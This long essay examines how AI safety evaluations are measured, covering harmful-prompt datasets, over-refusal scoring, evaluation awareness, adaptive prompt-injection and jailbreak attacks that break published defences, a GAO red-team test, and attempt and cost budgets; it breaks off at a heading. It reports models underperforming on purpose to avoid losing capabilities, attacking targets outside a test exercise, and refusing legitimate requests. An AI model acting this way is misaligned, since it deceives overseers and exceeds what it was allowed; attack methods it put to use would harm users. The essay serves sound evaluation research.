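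Beyer and colleagues re-examined a claim by OpenAI researchers that reasoning models such as o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than other leading models. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a chart. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 247, a clear difference (p ≈ 0.004). On the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Sonnet to 222, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12). The public datasets alone therefore do not establish that o1 is better on both harmful and harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues still accept the overall finding because the OpenAI researchers also had larger internal datasets.

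Their calculation treats the two models' answers as separate samples, but both models received the same prompts. A paired test, which uses only the prompts where the models differed, could give a very different result. The exact paired p-value on XSTest would be 0.002 if o1 got everything right that Sonnet did plus ten more prompts, but about 0.18 if the two models never failed on the same prompt. Readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth without results for each prompt.

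Some evaluations now use significance tests or larger datasets. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used an exact paired test and marked the statistically significant changes from the previous model. The share of safe responses fell significantly for gore, from 86.7% to 70.3%, and for sexual content, from 85.7% to 80.6%. The fall for hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%, was larger than the fall for sexual content but was not significant, which can happen when a category has fewer prompts. Beyer and colleagues name two larger public datasets, AILuminate and CoCoNot, as steps forward.

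Academic practice has changed less. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive alternatives to refusal, still uses two sets of 100 harmful prompts, along with the 520 in AdvBench and a random sample of 625 from BeaverTails.

There are good reasons to use small sets. Some automated attacks run the model hundreds of thousands of times for every prompt, and few university groups have the computing power to do that for thousands of prompts. Fifty prompts are also enough to show that an attack works if it succeeds on nearly all of them. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new dataset should come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers should base their main claims on the full set. That seems a reasonable compromise, though they worry that researchers would come to accept results from the subset as sufficient.

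Adding more test prompts does not help if the developer has trained the model on similar ones. Beyer and colleagues report that a model trained to resist attacks on a particular dataset looks more robust when tested on that dataset or a similar one. They recommend using separate datasets for training and testing, and introducing new test prompts regularly.

### Whether the prompts are harmful

A test of harmful compliance also needs prompts that a safe model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues checked a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of large technology companies. Without a jailbreak, models answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and in some categories they answered 80% to 94%. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless. The adult content category, for example, includes requests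 for tips on using adult dating apps and an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, which asked about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as generate campaign materials, but didn't ask it to do it. Llama 3, whose answers the compilers had published as examples, refused to answer the one prompt that was a clear violation.

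Harmless prompts inflate the failure rate in a simple way. Let *v* be the share of prompts that a safe model should refuse, *f* the rate at which the model answers those, and *h* the rate at which it answers the others. If the judge counts every answer as a failure, then

measured failure rate = *vf* + (1 − *v*)*h*

An ideal model that refuses every real violation (*f* = 0) and answers everything else (*h* = 1) would have a failure rate of 20% on the ten political prompts if all seven borderline prompts count as violations, and 90% if none do. The original study reported attack success above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a breach of OpenAI's policy. The prompts cannot support that conclusion. A model could also improve its score by refusing legitimate questions about campaigning.

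Classifying the seven borderline prompts requires judgement, and another reader might classify some of them differently. Developers have the same problem with their own benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% in the hate category, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations.

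Automatic screening only partly keeps harmless prompts out of a test set. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used GPT-4o to sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, and took 500 of its questions from the harmful group. A manual check of 100 prompts agreed with GPT-4o's labels 78% of the time. That figure covers all three groups, so it does not show how many of the 500 questions are harmless.

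Omissions can bias a result in the other direction. Beyer and colleagues note that common datasets consist mainly of short, single-turn English prompts with a repetitive structure. They think this helps fairly simple attacks succeed when they depart from the pattern, for instance by using another language.

### Different harms on the same system

Developers do not defend all categories of harmful requests equally. A universal jailbreak is an attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies says that on one model his team took about five hours to find one for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributes the difference to companies investing in defenses against a narrow set of dangerous requests. A system card can therefore accurately report strong safeguards shortly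 before users post toxic output from the same model.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. He also does not list the other categories. But the difference is thirtyfold, so even if the measurement were quite inaccurate, a good result for biological misuse would still be little evidence of safety against fraud or harassment.

Failure rates are hard to compare between categories because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing failure rates makes more sense if each category's prompts come from real use, because the rates then show which failures happen more often in practice.

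Small differences in a task can affect results as much as its category. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%), so testing only this version would have made the model look much safer.

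### Models that recognise a test

Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the AISI exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says evaluation awareness is when a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being evaluated, and potentially adjusts its behaviour. If a model does adjust its behaviour, even a test that exactly copies a real task can give the wrong rate for that behaviour.

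A test can understate a model's risk if the model behaves well because it expects to be graded, or overstate it if the model acts carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are simulated, AISI's result is weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. But AISI notes that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

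Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The model learned from the context that a high score might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. In one test, it had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. However, in 52% of the samples with this incentive, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was being evaluated, compared with 0% of otherwise similar samples without the incentive.

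The contrast suggests that the incentive itself led the model to recognise the test, but it does not show that this awareness changed the answers. Even if every error fell in the 48% of samples where the model voiced no suspicion, accuracy in those samples would still be about 99.2%, so the high accuracy does not depend on the samples where it did. The test cannot rule out that the model recognised it without writing this down.

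Apollo's results give some reason to think that its tests can detect sandbagging. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities, and GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's sandbagging tasks. But a model that had learned to behave well only in tests it could recognise would be harder to catch.

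The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from a different group of tests, so they are not comparable with the 52%. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment.

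These percentages cover only the awareness that a model expresses in its written reasoning. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, points out that Astra writes out less than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher. A model can also recognise a test without understanding it. Forkast, a news site, reports that in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was entirely wrong about what the test measured. Comparing aware with unaware samples does not show whether awareness affects behaviour, because the most artificial tests may also be the least tempting.

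Testers can narrow the gap between test tasks and real use by starting from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final turn of each with simulated tools, keeping the earlier conversation fixed. Its monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced awareness probably does not explain its advantage. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, since its customers' tasks differ from those of its staff.

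### When the deployment mix is unknown

Nobody knows before release what mix of requests people will send, but testers can publish a pass rate for each category and let readers apply their own weights. A company that already runs a similar system can estimate the weights from its logs. If it can't estimate them, it can use the lowest category rate as a minimum, because the overall pass rate on the tested requests can't fall below that rate however the categories are weighted.

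In OpenAI's workplace tests of Astra, 3.0% of the tests ended in a misaligned outcome under the default policy on when the agent must ask for approval. The rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions, 4.5% for data leaks and zero for destructive actions. For a company whose agent makes purchases, the 4.3% is more relevant than the overall rate. That company could expect a lower rate in ordinary work, because OpenAI designed the scenarios to be difficult, but it could not calculate how much lower by reweighting the test results.

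Reweighting corrects the balance between categories but does not correct the choice of prompts within them. It cannot convert GPT-5.5's failure rate on difficult harassment prompts into a rate for ordinary ones. It also cannot account for a category or language that the test left out.

A weighted average can also hide severe harm from rare requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon of mass destruction, and the system wrongly helps half the time. This adds only 0.0005 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but a service with 100 million requests a day would give such help 500 times a day. Sampling traffic may miss these requests, since a random sample of 54,218 would have only about a 42% chance of including even one. Testers therefore have to write such requests deliberately and report the results separately.

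The usual mix of requests matters little when someone sets out to misuse a system. If they know that System A passes the test on 99.9% of requests in one category and 80% in another, they can choose the second category, where the system fails 20% of the time, even if ordinary users rarely make such requests. That 20% is an average over prompts, and a malicious user can look for the prompts that work best.

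## What the attacker knows and can adapt

How well a malicious user can search for a weak spot depends on what they know and can do. Every tester makes choices about the attacker, such as which tools to allow and how freely the attacker can adapt, and readers have to guess any choices the tester doesn't state.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a change in the input would alter any internal value or output. At the next level, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can send inputs and see the scores the model assigns to each possible next token. At the lowest level, the attacker can send inputs but sees only the finished text. Customers of a chat service usually have the lowest level of access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the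 highest.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. They may have read exactly how a filter works without being able to inspect it, or have a model's weights without knowing which filters an operator has added. How freely an attacker can adapt also depends partly on the provider. If the provider suspends accounts after a few flagged requests, the attacker must open new accounts to keep revising the attack.

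### Security against a class of attackers

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through staff, publications and probing, and an operator can replace a key much faster than a design. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents by assuming that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

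Modern cryptographers also define security against a whole class of attackers. Typically, a scheme is secure if every attacker whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length has only a negligible chance of breaking it. That class includes attackers with methods nobody has thought of yet, so a list of failed attacks cannot establish security in this sense. Cryptographers instead try to prove that breaking the scheme would require solving a problem they believe to be hard.

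Refusal training and filters come with no such proof, so testers have to run attacks and see what happens. Let α(*A*) be the attack success probability for a particular attacker *A*, with the system and goals held fixed. The worst case over a class of attackers 𝒜 is

V(𝒜) = the largest α(*A*) for any *A* in 𝒜

A test estimates α for one attacker, or for a few. That gives

α(tested attacker) ≤ V(class containing that attacker) ≤ V(any larger class)

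If the tested attacker has a high success rate, the worst case for any class that includes that attacker is therefore at least as bad. For example, if a novice can break a system, the worst case over novices and experts must be at least that bad. But the worst case can be higher than a low measured rate, because another member of the class might do better.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much better a different attacker could do against 12 published defences for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests generally used either fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or general-purpose attack programs that had small computing budgets and were not adjusted to the defence.

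The new attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidates, scores how well each one works against the defended system, selects the promising ones and uses them to update the next round. Four families of attack used this loop in different ways:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, with a reward for success.
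- Search-based attacks keep a population of candidates and have a language model produce variations on the best.
- Human red teamers revise attacks by hand. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge do not explain the results in the table.

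| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that mark, repeat or reinforce what the model should do | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%; RPO 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%; StruQ every case tried; MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Has a separate detector screen inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%; PIGuard 71% |
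| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about | MELON 95%; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defences that try to keep an agent focused on the user's task when it reads material from strangers. Nasr and colleagues tested both against fixed and search-based attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of attack. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. The 1% figure is the low end of the fixed results, so the typical gap may be somewhat smaller. Part of the gap also arises because an adaptive attacker gets many tries at each goal.

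Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers in the table are not necessarily comparable across defences. The team followed each original paper's test procedure, so both the tasks and the attack vary from one defence to the next. The table therefore does not establish that PIGuard, at 71%, is the best of the 12. The results do show that each defence can fail badly, which is what the researchers set out to test.

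An "adaptive" attacker can be one who revises after each failure or one who has studied the defence's design, and the results for MELON roughly separate the effects of the two. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and treats matching actions as a sign of an injection. Without any information about this design, the search-based attack succeeded 76% of the time by keeping what worked. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, it succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore gave MELON some protection, but the attack usually succeeded with feedback alone, which would be hard to deny to an attacker who can use the product.

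The competition also showed that a better-informed attacker isn't always more successful. The search-based attack succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, while the human participants, who had only limited information and feedback, collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any one of the hundreds of participants broke it. Nasr and colleagues also found that gradient-based attacks, which need the most access, are still unreliable against language models. In principle, extra access makes the strongest possible attack more successful, but the attack used in a given test may make poor use of it.

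### Forty vulnerable cases

He et al. compared fixed and adaptive prompt injections against seven defences. The adaptive attackers were six programs that revise the injection in response to what the defended agent does. The researchers took the highest success rate of each kind of attack against each defence, then averaged across defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

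However, the fixed and adaptive attacks were not run on the same set of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Running all six programs on that many would have cost too much, so the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases, chosen because at least one fixed attack had already worked on them when the model had no defence. The 50% success rate is therefore for cases known to be vulnerable, and even for those, 20 successes in 40 give a 95% interval of about 34% to 66%.

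This selection could account for much of the measured gap. Suppose that vulnerable cases make up 40% of the full set, and that adaptive attacks succeed in 41.8% of them and in 10% of the others. The success rate over the full set would then be

0.4 × 41.8% + 0.6 × 10% = 22.7%

which is barely above the 21.7% for fixed attacks. The 40% and the 10% are invented, and the real gap may be much larger. Running the fixed attacks against each defence on the same 40 cases would show how much of the rise comes from the attacker.

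An attacker who can adapt and can also use the fixed list should never do worse than the list alone, but the programs in this study sometimes did. The best of the six broke the undefended Qwen model in only 23 of the 40 cases, although at least one fixed attack had worked in each. Calling an attack adaptive describes how it works, but readers still need evidence that it is strong.

The two studies also found very different results for the same defence, Prompt Sandwiching. Attacks on it succeeded more than 95% of the time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, but no more than 27.5% of the time on Qwen in the tests by He and colleagues, who used the same benchmark and a search attack with the earlier study's default settings. The target model is one possible reason. An injection counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task, and a small model may fail at that task even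 when it follows the injected instructions. If so, part of the apparent robustness comes from the model's limited ability and would disappear with a more capable model.

### Persistence without special tools

Attackers can adapt without search programs. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and it published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators asked two of the platforms for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms' safeguards responded, for instance by refusing or removing information, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. Within 12 hours, each platform had produced information that GAO judged feasible to use in an attack.

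According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), GAO's investigators started with ready-made prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised follow-ups based on each system's answers, and these worked on all four. If GAO had stopped after the ready-made prompts, it would have reported no successes.

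The test result applies most directly to a patient person who knows some common techniques. It comes close to showing what an unskilled user can do, which is how it is often read, but the investigators only posed as ordinary people with limited AI knowledge, and Brinsa does not say how much they actually knew. They could spend up to 24 working hours on each platform, and they paid for subscriptions to three of the services to get higher usage limits. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

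ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform, assigned the scenarios at random and did not disclose which platform gave which result. One success in one run is compatible with almost any success rate for that platform. The test shows that such a person can succeed with each of the four products, but it can't rank the products or show how often the person would succeed.

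The companies disputed how widely the result applies more than the result itself. In *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press report, Mascaro (2026) writes that Anthropic said it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99% of the responses were acceptable, yet the test still produced information GAO considered usable. A persistent attacker needs only a few bad answers, so the share of acceptable responses is a poor guide to how such a conversation will end.

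Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, went further and said that if Congress does not act, it is only a matter of time before someone uses AI to carry out a major attack. Her prediction about real attackers depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and what else they would need. GAO used experts and site visits to assess whether the information was usable. The investigators did not build a device, and they found some errors in the plans, such as roads in the wrong place.

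### The strongest attacker or a realistic one

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers a test should use. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to its design and whose computing budget is not artificially restricted. The defender has to commit first, and the attacker can then study the defence for as long as they like. If a weak attacker rarely succeeds, the reason may be the attacker's weakness rather than the defence's strength, and a tester cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

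A skilled person can also find a universal jailbreak and post it online, where people with no skill can copy it until the developer responds. A test designed around unskilled attackers working alone would miss this, even if most real attackers are unskilled.

The opposing view is that a test should use the kind of attacker its claim is about. A company choosing an email filter, for example, mainly wants to know how many of the attacks it will face will get through. Nasr and colleagues addressed a different question. They write that they were studying whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. They also accept that detectors are useful in practice for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

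The search program that attacked the filters received the detector's confidence score after each try. Outsiders may lack this advantage, because a provider can withhold the score from its users. The 71% for PIGuard and the rates above 90% for the other filters may therefore overstate how often an attacker would succeed if they could see only whether a message got through. The human participants still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting, so withholding the score would not make the filters safe.

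A simple average shows what is at stake. Suppose a defence stops all but 1% of fixed attacks and lets through 95% of adaptive ones, roughly as the two prompting defences did. If *q* is the share of attacks that are adaptive, then

overall success rate = (1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 95%

The overall attack success rate is 1.9% if one attack in 100 is adaptive and 10.4% if one in 10 is. A worst-case test would report 95% for this defence, nearly the same as for no defence, even though the defence would stop most attacks in the first situation. But nobody knows *q*, the share of attacks that are adaptive, in advance, and it tends to rise as attackers learn that the old attacks have stopped working. An average is also the wrong measure when a single success would be a catastrophe, as with rare requests for help with weapons of mass destruction.

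Realism best justifies limits on the attacker's access and budget. It is a much weaker reason to test with a fixed list of attacks, since real attackers react to what they see. GAO's investigators did so using only ordinary accounts and improvised follow-ups. Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defence's design is also risky, since the search program did well against MELON without knowing its design. A reasonable default for a realistic test is therefore an attacker who has a customer's access and a plausible budget, knows how the defence works, and can revise attacks freely.

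The choice of attacker determines what a tester can say afterwards.

| Attacker in the test | If attacks mostly fail | If attacks mostly succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of known attacks | The system blocks these attacks, and so people who merely copy them | Anyone who finds the list can get through |
| Adaptive, with a customer's access | The system held against this attacker, with this skill and budget | People with similar skill and access can get through |
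| Adaptive, with knowledge of the design and extra access | Weaker attackers will probably fail too, if the tester used these advantages well | The defence can be broken, but the rate for ordinary attackers remains unknown |

RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, belongs in the middle row. It trains an agent to check, before each action, that the action follows from the user's task. None of the six programs succeeded in more than 3 of the 40 cases on either model, a much better result than the other defences achieved. This supports the claim that these programs, with at most a few hundred queries per case, seldom get past RETA on two small models. It does not yet support a claim about the attacker the paper describes, who knows everything about the defence except the credentials. The programs get information about RETA mainly from the agent's behaviour, whereas a person who had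 read the paper could target the check directly.

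## How many attempts the attacker gets

The success rate a tester reports depends heavily on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries, queries, hours or dollars the attacker may use on each goal. A patient attacker might make thousands of queries per case, more than the programs that tested RETA made.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

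1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

A test covers many goals, some easier to achieve than others. With *n* goals, the expected success rate is the average of their separate chances:

success rate with *K* attempts = (1/*n*) × [(1 − (1 − *p*₁)ᴷ) + … + (1 − (1 − *p*ₙ)ᴷ)]

When *K* is 1, this is the average of the *p*s, which is the one-shot ASR. For larger *K*, it also depends on how the *p*s vary across the goals.

Two imaginary systems each have a one-shot ASR of 2%. In System C, 2% of goals succeed on every attempt and the rest never succeed. In System D, every goal succeeds on 2% of attempts.

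| Attempts per goal | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 2% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 2% | 86.7% |

Systems C and D would look the same in a one-shot test, with about 20 successes each from one attempt at each of 1,000 goals. Ten attempts at each of 100 goals would use the same total number of attempts and show the difference, since the attacker would achieve about two goals against System C and about 18 against System D. However, 100 goals represent the task distribution less well than 1,000.

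If attempts are independent, then for a given average one-shot success rate, the attacker's success rate over any number of attempts is highest when all goals are equally likely to break. When the risk is uneven, more goals break easily, and extra attempts on those goals add little. Putting a published one-shot rate into the formula, which assumes equal risk, therefore gives an upper limit on the attacker's success rate rather than a forecast of it.

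Which rate matters depends on the harm. Over 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, both systems would produce about 200 successes. If every success does separate damage, as a fraudulent payment does, the two are equally bad and the one-shot rate describes them well. If the attacker needs only one success per goal, System D is far worse. The attempts can also be spread across many people, since a thousand people who each try once give a system as many chances to fail as one person who tries a thousand times.

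### Uneven risk in Claude Opus 5

Anthropic published results for Opus 5 on a prompt injection benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. The model ran with thinking on and without added safeguards.

If every attempt had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 2.96%. Rounding cannot explain why the reported figure is lower, because even a one-shot rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The gap suggests that the risk is concentrated in some scenarios. For example, the numbers fit a pattern in which each attempt has a 6.1% chance of success in 3.3% of cases and no chance in the others. Many other patterns also fit, and 28 scenarios provide little evidence about which is right.

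GPT-5.6 Sol shows a larger gap on the same benchmark. Its rate was 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% within 15, whereas equal risk would give 37.6%. Anthropic describes Sol as 10 times as likely as Opus 5 to fall to an attack, which is true at 15 attempts. At one attempt the ratio is about 15. (Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards.)

Two of Anthropic's tests with Shade come close to Systems C and D. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with thinking on and no added safeguards. The last column gives the formula's prediction if every scenario carries the same risk.

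| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Prediction under equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The success rates per attempt are almost identical, but the attacker broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 graphical-interface scenarios. All 15 successes in 2,800 graphical-interface attempts came from that scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. The other 13 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts each. Shade learns as it goes, so its attempts are not independent and the last column is only a rough estimate. The same calculation would have put Opus 4.6 at nearly 100% after 200 attempts, well above the reported 78.6%.

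A configuration can also look safer by the success rate per attempt but less safe by the number of scenarios broken. In the graphical interface, 7.14% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded with thinking on and 6.21% with it off, but the attacker broke 7 scenarios with thinking on and 9 with it off. In coding, the success rate per attempt against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with added safeguards, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Differences this small may well be due to chance. Still, a developer who published only one count could report either an improvement or a decline, depending on which one it was.

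### The best of 392 responses

Researchers sometimes compare attacks that had very different budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one such comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their own method against Llama 2 13B, an open model, and 31% for GCG, an established gradient-based attack.

Huang's method left the request unchanged and collected 8 responses under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model then chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG used 500 steps to refine text to add to the prompt, then collected one response.

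The two percentages therefore estimate different quantities. If the scoring model always picks a successful response when there is one, the estimands are

α(best of 392) = Pr[at least one of 392 responses succeeds]

α(one-shot) = Pr[the only response succeeds]

A prompt that works 1% of the time contributes 1% to a single-attempt success rate and about 98% to a best-of-392 rate. More prompts or a perfect judge would not make the two rates comparable. Huang's method may still be the better attack, but the scores of 89% and 31% are not evidence that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on the best of 392 of its 500 intermediate versions. That would equalise the number of responses but not the total computation, since GCG also has to calculate each refinement.

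They then tested how much the sampling settings themselves had contributed. Using 100 prompts and two sizes of Llama 2, they drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel out in the one-shot average, but the best-of-49 ASR still rises because going from 0% to 2% per attempt raises a prompt's chance of at least one success in 49 attempts from 0% to 63%.

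In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts, with no jailbreak, to the 7B version of Llama 2. They sent each prompt 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts with one response each. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most were below 60%. Repeating a plain prompt may therefore work better than most of these methods.

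Many of the "harmful" requests in this prompt set turned out to be harmless, and a judge's occasional false positives build up over 50 attempts, so the 83% is not the share of dangerous requests that Llama 2 will eventually answer. The two studies also used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The experiment does support a better baseline for new jailbreaks. Anyone who reports a best-of-*K* result for one should also report what *K* plain requests achieve.

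### Computing, hours and money

A count of attempts ignores how much computation each one takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points out that this can vary by orders of magnitude between attacks. It proposes plotting the success rate against the average computation used per prompt, measured in basic arithmetic operations. One summary of the curve is the amount of computation at which the attack first reaches a chosen success rate, such as 50%. Another is the area under the curve, which is larger when an attack succeeds early. Plotting GCG and Huang's method this way would show which one has the higher success rate at each amount of computation.

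When the attackers are people, testers can measure their effort in hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold difference. For the first model, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, but the second required a new attack. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

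A final success rate would not have shown this improvement, since both models were eventually broken. But the comparison appears to rest on one search per model, and search times can vary a lot. If they follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of such comparisons. The second model also required a new attack, which is further evidence that it was harder to break, and perhaps better evidence than the ratio.

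AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone else had already spent finding the publicly known weakness.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies with combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

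| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The averages of $58 and $278 come from dividing the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the finds were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first success:

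cost ≈ price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before one works

This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and discards those that fail on more than half. It then fully tests the rest on about a hundred requests. The estimate also includes a correction for near-duplicates.

The price of an attack depends heavily on the method, even for the same model, domain and set of random combinations. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, its cheapest domain. With the second method, the price is $206, and cyber becomes the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. An attacker who skipped the quick screen and gave every combination the full test would pay $954.

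The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. The amounts are for random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which would cost something to build. The expert's combinations worked against Grok 77% of the time, compared with 6% for random ones, but nobody estimated what the expert's experience would cost. The announcement overstates the result when it says that a $58 attack on Grok worked "across every domain we tested". A universal jailbreak had to work in only one domain, and the team found none for Grok in biology.

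### What it means that two models held

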